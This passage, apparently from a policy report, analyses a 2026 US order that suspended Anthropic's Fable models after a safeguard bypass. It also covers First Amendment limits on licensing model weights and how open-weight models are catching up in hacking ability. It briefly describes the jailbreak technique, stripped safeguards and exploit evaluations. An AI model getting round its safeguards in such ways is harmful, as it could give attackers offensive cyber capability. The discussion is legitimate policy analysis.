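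The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would address the first doubt by amending the 2018 Act so that BIS could control remote access to items its regulations cover. The bill's Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, said it was needed because the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Critics of the June order infer from the bill that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators also write bills to settle doubts about powers that an agency may already have. It also would not resolve the other doubt, since a model would still have to be an item that the regulations cover.

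The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still pending at the end of June, and later seems to have missed its best chance of passing in 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The three are apparently the AI Overwatch, Match and Chip Security Acts, which Chow (2026) mentions in a report on the plan, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

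The Commerce Department did not wait for the Senate, and by mid-November it had issued a regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced computing power (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). The rule covers chips rather than models, but it suggests that the department no longer considers remote use outside its authority.

### The Legion lawsuit

A court could have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion used Fable to develop its product, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion claimed that the shutdown had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm because competitors would get so far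 ahead that it could not catch up.

Legion asked the judge to vacate the order. According to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it mainly argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export laws. Legion had little choice of argument because the 2018 Act exempts most of the department's actions under it from the usual statute for challenging agency decisions. A challenger therefore can't simply complain that officials acted hastily or explained themselves badly.

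The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was about more than the company. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, she warned that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption.

Anthropic never sued. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find negotiation faster than litigation, and for any single company that is probably right. But negotiating leaves the government's legal authority untested in court. A short order can end before a judge decides whether it was lawful, and the government can send another letter while the same legal doubts remain.

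### The argument over the order

The security case for the order starts from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic had also said publicly that no filter is perfect, and if someone gets past Fable's filters, hostile intelligence services could gain that ability by opening an account. An official who learns of a bypass can't know how much further it goes, and waiting for a full study would leave the model open to attackers in the meantime. Compared with that risk, a few weeks without a product that was three days old looks like a small loss.

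Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, disputes the facts. Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could release almost no new models. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to order recalls, but wanted Congress to grant it through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

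Anthropic's later tests strengthened this case. Less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The bypass would therefore have given Chinese military intelligence nothing it could not get from a Chinese model.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, and the government has not published its own assessment. Anthropic does report that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. When asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, Kessler would not confirm or deny that the call took place. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks by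 another part of the department.

The two sides also describe the hours before the letter differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. The company's statement mentions no such request. The four House members asked whether officials had first invited Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily. An order is much easier to defend if it followed a refusal than if it came without warning.

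Some observers suspected that the government issued the order because of a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this theory, since officials also wanted limits on a company they were not fighting. However, OpenAI received only a request, not an order.

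On the evidence now public, the bypass did not justify the recall. Officials may have had good reason to fear something worse on 12 June, but if so, it is odd that they first exempted Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, and kept the more heavily protected one off the market for four more days. That makes sense only if they trusted the listed users more than any filter, which is the thinking behind a sector-based restriction.

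### Export controls as a standing threat

Officials have since made clear that they could do so again. Executive Order 14409 describes its review of new models as voluntary. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company take part, and he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not go through the order's review.

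Michael went further in an October interview described in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). He is a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force and manages its relations with the AI companies. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent. Those limits bound companies such as Netscape but not people who copied the code. Michael's threat likewise works on a company that runs its own model on its own servers and wants to stay in business, but not on people who copy a model.

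BIS could make the power more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that it identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in the export list's existing temporary category for new items. Developers would then know beforehand whether a model was likely to need a licence. But Kessler did not sound keen on rules in general, and told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

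### Who lost access, for how long and at what cost

The order excluded every foreigner it was meant to exclude, but it also cut off every American customer, even though Americans were still allowed to use Fable. It was completely effective at keeping out prohibited users but failed to preserve access for permitted ones.

The order lasted 18 days, or 14 for the organisations on the Mythos list. Switching the models off took an evening, but letting a selected group back in took two weeks of almost daily meetings, even though Anthropic had already vetted its partners and needed no new technology to serve them. A government starting without a list of vetted users would probably need much longer. The order lasted long enough to get one bypass blocked and to win officials a larger role in future releases. It could do little to keep hacking ability from foreign intelligence services in the long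 run, because Fable went back on sale worldwide with one more filter.

The order's effects went beyond lost work. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The research firm Gartner told companies that it was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and probably not the last. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised "borderless access", according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), which argues that the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order can have affected only the release date and the sales pitch, but it gave customers abroad a new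 reason to consider Z.ai's offer.

Hardly anyone needed to evade the order. The models were off for everyone, so there was no approved account to borrow or steal, and customers could use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. The list of 26 June brought back approved accounts, which could be shared or stolen, but the department lifted the controls four days later, too soon to tell whether the list would have kept outsiders away.

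## Whether the state can license the publication of code or weights

Lutnick's letters concerned models that Anthropic ran on its own servers. To keep a capable model inside a few sectors, a government would also have to stop developers from publishing its weights. In the United States, such a rule raises a question under the First Amendment's protection of speech. If publishing code or weights counts as speech, officials can't simply require a licence first. Courts began to consider whether computer code is speech in the 1990s but never settled the matter, and the status of weights also remains open.

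### Why courts distrust a licence to publish

In American law, a prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it reaches the public. Courts judge it more strictly than punishment after publication. If the state prosecutes a magazine for an article, readers have already seen the article and the prosecutor has to prove the case in court. Under a licensing scheme, an official can keep the article from appearing at all, and the public can't judge whether the official was right. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that applicants may censor themselves to please the officials who decide, and that those officials can hide abuses of their power. The court cited a report in which sellers of encryption products said they had good reason not to complain publicly about the licensing process. *We're Setting Guardrails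 on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) raises a related concern that the government can punish AI companies under few clear limits.

The exception for national security is narrow. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin found that an article on how a hydrogen bomb works met this test, and he stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing it. The government dropped the case, ending the restraint, after another newspaper published a letter with similar information (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

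Mark and Scher distinguish an order against a particular publication from a licensing scheme that lets people publish after a review. They expect courts to treat a rule on releasing model weights as a licensing scheme, which can be lawful if it has enough procedural safeguards.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three men challenged the encryption export rules in the 1990s. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code of several ciphers. Officials said he could, but when he asked about a disk containing the same code, they told him it was a munition. He sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

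Judge Charles Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but he upheld the rule because the government objected to what the disk would help foreigners do, not to any idea on it. He found it rational to treat the book differently, since a reader would have to type or scan the code before using it. Karn argued that foreigners could already get the same programs on the internet, but Richey declined to second-guess the President's judgement on foreign policy. An appeals court later sent the case back because the rules had changed. After the Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on most public source code in January 2000, Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* he wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

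Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages. Export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint. Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of any good hash function, and Bernstein wrote it partly to demonstrate that the distinction made no sense. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

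Bernstein sued in 1995, and on 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority answered that having a practical function doesn't remove the protection that expression would otherwise have. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, comparing source code to a tool for building an encryption machine. He thought that most people who export the code want the machine and have no interest in discussing the code.

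The ruling never took effect. The Department of Justice (1999) announced the next day that the export rules remained in force, and in June it asked for a rehearing. On 30 September a majority of the court's active judges granted one and withdrew the May opinion, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). Lawyers still cite the May opinion for its reasoning, but it binds no court. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back to the trial court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. He lost in 2003 because the trial judge held that he lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue), according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

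Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that four of the five programs he submitted were subject to the licensing rules. They also said he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export an electronic edition if it contained controlled code. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

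The Sixth Circuit left the rules in place but told the trial court to reconsider the case under the January 2000 version and to weigh the code's practical function when judging the government's reasons. National security could outweigh Junger's interest, but the government would have to prove that the harms were real and that the rule would materially reduce them. Richey had not asked for that proof. Junger then settled to protect his victory, as he explained in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. His is the only one of the three cases that left a binding appeals ruling, which applies only to the federal courts of Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

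None of the cases reached the Supreme Court, because the government removed most of the restrictions the three men were challenging while the cases were still in the lower courts. Officials never had to defend their licensing system before the justices, and Junger did not have to risk his ruling there. The legal question is still open, and AI companies and officials now face it again.

### Corley and the function of code

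The film studios' case against Eric Corley went further towards regulating code. Corley published a hacker magazine, *2600*, and its website offered DeCSS, a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that code is speech. But it held that the law targeted what the program did when run, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule can stand if it serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The court upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

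Later courts have mostly followed that approach. Mark and Scher list rulings in which judges let the government control computer files for making guns and software that simulates nuclear reactors. Some of these judges doubted that the software was speech and others never decided the question, but all accepted the government's interest in what the software could do.

However, Corley did not need permission to publish. Congress had defined the forbidden tool in a statute, and the studios had to prove in court that DeCSS met the definition. The ruling supports a ban on distributing a clearly defined dangerous tool much more than it supports a system in which officials decide case by case who may publish.

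### Why published weights fall outside export controls

US export rules do not cover most published software and technology, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A company that posts its weights for anyone to download is publishing in this sense. The position is less clear for developers who release weights under licences that limit redistribution.

Under the exclusion, if BIS put a certain kind of model on its control list, a company would need a licence to send the weights privately to one laboratory in Shanghai but could post them publicly without one. This would give companies a reason to publish weights to avoid the licence requirement. BIS kept the exclusion when it wrote its short-lived 2025 category for model weights. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) found that the controls on AI software applied only to closed weights.

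*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the problem "effectively unsolvable", which overstates the legal difficulty, because the exclusion is in BIS's own regulations and the agency can amend them. In 1996 officials denied encryption software the exclusion that covered other published software, and in 1997 Judge Patel, who heard Bernstein's case at trial, gave that unequal treatment as a reason for striking the rules down. Denying the exclusion to AI weights alone would invite the same objection.

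### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher agree, and expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the resulting weights. They compare weights to object code, the binary code that a processor runs, and say the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in *Bernstein*. However, the court expressed no opinion on object code, because the case did not involve any. The comparison may still be sound, but *Bernstein* doesn't settle whether object code is protected.

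People on the other side point to what weights produce and how researchers use them. An essay in Lawfare calls language models "pure speech" because they are built from human expression and model it. If so, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing and using open models.

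The First Amendment can protect a file that nobody can read. It plainly protects digital photographs, which are stored as long lists of numbers. But model weights are more like a machine for producing text than like a text, because they produce answers to questions that the developer never saw, while a photograph's file always produces the picture that the photographer chose.

The best plaintiff would probably be a researcher in Bernstein's position, such as one who alters a small model to support a claim about how models store facts and publishes the weights so that others can check it. To them, the weights are part of a scientific argument. A company that releases a large model to win customers would find it harder to show that it was communicating an idea, although it could still argue that the model's users are communicating ideas.

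Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the outcome doesn't depend on the label, because a law against sending dangerous weights would target what the weights do, and courts have upheld such laws even for source code. This is probably right for a model with a demonstrated ability to help make a biological weapon, but it is less convincing for a sector-based restriction. Weights can't be published to hospitals alone, so the state would have to refuse publication of every capable model, which would also deny them to millions of people with harmless purposes. If weights are speech, this would burden a lot of speech. The government would also struggle to prove that refusing an American developer reduces any harm if an equally good foreign model is already available for download, unless the judge defers to it as Richey did.

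### The safeguards a licensing law would need

The basic test comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required a short and definite time limit, prompt review by a court, and a censor who goes to court and carries the burden of proof. Judges disagree on whether the government must always start the court case itself. Courts also require clear standards, because an official with unlimited discretion can find a reason to refuse anything. The encryption rules fell well short of these requirements.

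| Safeguard | Encryption rules that Bernstein challenged | What a law on weights could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Case-by-case judgement of national security and foreign policy interests | A list of dangerous abilities and published criteria for judging them |
| Quick decision | 90 days, but no limit once an application went to the President | A fixed deadline, after which the developer may publish |
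| Court review | None of the final decision | An appeal to a federal judge on a short timetable |
| Burden on the government | The exporter had to win approval | Officials must prove the danger to justify a refusal |

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because a court that later decided weights are speech would otherwise strike down the whole system. The administration's 2026 framework would be a poor template because developers can't read its standards.

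The safeguards would weaken enforcement somewhat. If officials miss the deadline, the developer can publish the weights, and nobody can recall them. Testing a capable model for every serious danger may well take longer than a court would allow. A court might not require all the safeguards if it found the rule content-neutral, meaning that the rule regulates only how people distribute speech, regardless of what the speech says. Mark and Scher think some safety tests would not be content-neutral, because they examine what a model writes.

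### Why a new statute is necessary

The 2018 export-control statute covers exports and releases to foreigners, but a sector-based restriction would mostly bind Americans. BIS could perhaps use the statute to restrict a foreign hospital, but not to stop an American dentist from using a model or an American student from downloading one. The President's order of June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licence. Congress would therefore have to pass a law to impose the restriction.

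Agencies sometimes stretch old statutes to cover new problems, but the Supreme Court has made that harder. Under the major questions doctrine, set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before deciding a matter of vast economic and political significance. Deciding which industries may use the best AI models would surely qualify. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court also ended the forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

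The government has a partial answer in the courts' long reluctance to interfere in national security, and Cremean expects them to uphold export decisions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has written that the Supreme Court has not applied the major questions doctrine to national security. These arguments support a letter about Russian intelligence officers better than a rule about dentists. Even where Congress has barred most lawsuits over export decisions, courts still hear constitutional claims, as Richey did in Karn's case.

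Presidents impose most sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which Congress amended in 1988 and 1994 so that they can't use it to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and compact discs, in any format. Karn's lawyers cited this provision in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, when the export rules rested on emergency powers because the ordinary statute had lapsed. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. No one knows whether weights are informational materials, but a President who tried to stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model by emergency order would have to argue that they aren't. The protection doesn't cover items under certain export controls, so putting weights on a control list first could strengthen the President's case.

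### Rules on publishers and rules on users

A rule that tells the provider of a hosted model which customers to serve doesn't stop anyone from publishing. The excluded customers could still object, because the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver foreign communist propaganda only if the recipient asked for it. An excluded firm could argue that it has a similar right to receive the model's answers.

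An excluded firm has a real free-speech claim, but a weaker one than a publisher's. Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a model's answers are not the words of a protected speaker, and that limits on them resemble rules about listening or loudspeakers, which courts judge less strictly. Mark and Scher would give somewhat more protection to text a person writes with a model, because it is the person's own speech. An excluded firm can still read, write and use older models.

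The choice of sectors could strengthen a First Amendment challenge. A rule that let banks use the best models but excluded newspapers and political campaigns would deny a writing tool to people whose work is speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell mainly on a few large newspapers, although the state had no apparent wish to censor them. A legislature could reduce this risk by restricting only dangerous abilities, such as writing software exploits, which newspapers seldom need.

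Most other countries' governments have more freedom to restrict publication than the US government does. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but permits restrictions that are necessary for aims such as national security, and it doesn't presume that requiring a licence to publish is unlawful. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. China already requires providers of public chatbots to register their models with regulators. The European Union does exempt software in the public domain from its export controls, but its legislators could change that exemption more easily than Congress could overcome the First Amendment.

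### The legal levers that survive

In the United States, a statute that limits who may use a hosted model for dangerous tasks is the easiest restriction to defend in court. Controls on private transfers of unpublished weights are also fairly easy to defend, because handing a file to a chosen foreign buyer looks more like a delivery than a publication. So are penalties for knowingly giving a capable model to a terrorist group. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training such groups even in peaceful skills. Mark and Scher go too far in extending that case to open releases. The Court relied on the speaker's direct coordination with the group and did not extend its holding to independent speech, and posting weights for the whole world involves no such coordination.

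A licence to publish weights might survive if Congress confined it to a few demonstrated dangers and included the safeguards. One meant to reserve all capable models for favoured sectors would probably fail in court, though that could take a long time. Patel ordered the government to stop enforcing the encryption rules against Bernstein's program in August 1997, but she suspended her order during the appeal, and the rules stayed in force until officials relaxed them in January 2000. If judges also left a rule on weights in force during an appeal, it could bind American publishers for two or three years, which might be long enough for software companies to repair their products. The rule would not bind a company such as Moonshot AI, which released its open-weight model Kimi K3 from China on 16 July 2026 (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

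## Models that anyone can download

Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Until then, the company could have turned away customers outside a list of approved sectors or closed the accounts of people who misused the model. Now anyone can download K3 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so downloading them over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours.

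### What a developer gives up by publishing

People can run a downloaded model without sending the developer anything, so the developer has no account to check or close. Open weights also "come with no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), because deleting the original file doesn't remove the copies other people have made. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models from which users have removed the safeguards, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

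A government could still ban firms outside the approved sectors from using open models. The ban would mostly exclude the people who pose the least risk, because the government could enforce it against a company with a reputation to protect, whose auditors or former employees might report violations, but hardly against a criminal with a rented server.

Honest users also benefit from this permanence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, lists the advantages in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An organisation can run an open model without sending data to a provider, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Legion LegalTech, which lost access to Fable overnight in June, could not have lost a model on its own computers that way.

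### How far open models trail closed ones

A restriction on closed models keeps an ability scarce only until an open model has it too. Researchers usually measure open models' lag behind closed ones in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

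The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December the best open model was still K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. By 3 December Fable 5.2 led with 368.

The lag at release can understate how long a closed model keeps its lead. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro overtook it on this index 148 days later. Fable 5.1 kept its lead for only 64 days, because it came out shortly before an open competitor. A government that restricted both models on their launch days would have gained more than twice as much time from restricting Fable 5 as from restricting Fable 5.1, and could not have known this beforehand.

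Other groups measure the gap differently. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates based on its own index of many benchmarks, with a separate index for hacking. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also had them attack simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks.

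| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

Open models fell slightly further behind closed models in general capability between October 2025 and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In hacking, however, AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

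All these figures count only closed models that the public could use. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Public tests may also overstate how well open models perform, since developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Long-term trends are even less reliable, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written. For that reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reject using a single set of tests for every year.

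The gap in months is also a poor measure of how much damage an open model can do, because some attacks don't require the best model. In October, Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Two weeks later, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

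### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October. It scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (both 53). Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had come so close to the frontier before.

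K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more training, and Moonshot found that this training had also made the model much better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's training exercises. Moonshot removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the general programming tasks. The company told Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, that it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

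Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own hacking test. The model gets a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel, and has three attempts to produce an attack that runs code of its choosing. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

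The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the extra training still raised the score by 47.7 points over K3, compared with the 57.2 points it would have added without filtering. Leaving out the hacking material therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement. The rest presumably came from better general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's unfiltered version would have beaten that score, so Moonshot kept its promise not to push open models further when it released the weaker version. But anyone who wanted a model that scored a few points higher could download V4.1-Flash instead.

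Government testers had seen how quickly the Kimi models were improving. In July, a joint team from AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3 while it was available only as a hosted model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 could not take full control of its target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The team published its findings on 23 July, and Moonshot published K3's weights four days later.

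K3.1 Pro has since closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted users only, anyone could download a model that was about as good at attacking these networks. Anthropic had predicted in June that this would take six to twelve months.

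### What licence terms achieved

Developers can also restrict a downloaded model by contract, as Meta, the owner of Facebook, has tried to do. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate. Meta may well have been right about nearly every applicant it approved, but a single leak was enough to make the weights available to people it had not approved.

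Meta opened the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, which prohibited military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised. The project became known because the researchers had published a paper about it, and a military laboratory that published nothing would probably have gone unnoticed.

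Days after the report, Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors from its military ban. Until then, the ban had constrained American defence companies, which follow licence terms to avoid lawsuits, but not the Chinese military researchers. Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese case as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce, and conclude that governments should worry more about who can get the weights than about what the licence permits.

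Licences work better when a developer wants credit or money from a large business. The licence for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A company of that size can't easily hide which model it uses, and Moonshot would know whom to sue.

### Verified downloads

Özcan and colleagues suggest in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers might one day give the weights of some models only to verified users for approved purposes, which they compare to restricted medical databases. This approach is the closest to a sector-based restriction on weights, because a developer could send them to hospitals and laboratories and refuse everyone else.

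Meta's first LLaMA release gave the model file only to approved recipients. The risk of a leak under such a scheme grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000. When an approved user of a hosted model shares a login, the provider can cancel it, but it can't cancel access to a leaked file.

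A developer could put a hidden mark in each copy of a model to identify who leaked it. That would deter researchers who value their careers, but not a thief who breaks into a university's computers. The developer could also let researchers examine the weights on secure machines without taking a copy away. That would be much safer, but the model would then be hosted, with unusually deep access, and a hospital could not run it on its own computers. Verified downloads suit a few laboratories studying a model for a limited time, but they would not work for a sector with thousands of members.

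### Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies

Governments could also act against the services that distribute and run open models. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people who want a banned model would need a site such as Hugging Face to get it or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and that US law can reach all of these companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, considers export controls useful for open models only at the right chokepoints.

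A duty to remove listed models would stop ordinary downloads. Most businesses would not go looking for a model that the main sites had removed, much as most people abroad in the 1990s never patched their browsers. Anyone who did look could still get it from foreign sites or directly from other users. In the United States, the duty would raise the same free-speech questions as any rule on publishing weights. Enforcing it would also take constant work, since Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models, many of them altered versions of others. A list of banned files would miss altered copies because their digital fingerprints differ.

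Cloud companies know who pays them and could check whether a customer belongs to a permitted sector. But they usually don't know which model a customer is running, and to find out they would have to inspect private work. A requirement to check customers would catch almost no users of smaller models, but it would catch more users of the largest ones, which need expensive machines that most people must rent.

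### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering the training data, as Moonshot did, affects everyone who uses the model, even after the developer has lost control of the file. It needs no identity check, but it can't favour one sector over another. A bank's security team gets the same weakened model as a thief, although Moonshot argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

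Moonshot's result suggests that filtering works poorly against hacking, because a model that understands programs well can work out a lot about how to break them. It might work better against biological weapons, where a model probably needs particular facts that ordinary laboratory texts don't contain. In either case, a well-funded group could train the missing knowledge back in. Unless a law requires filtering, the public can get whatever the least careful developer releases.

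### Would restriction make things worse?

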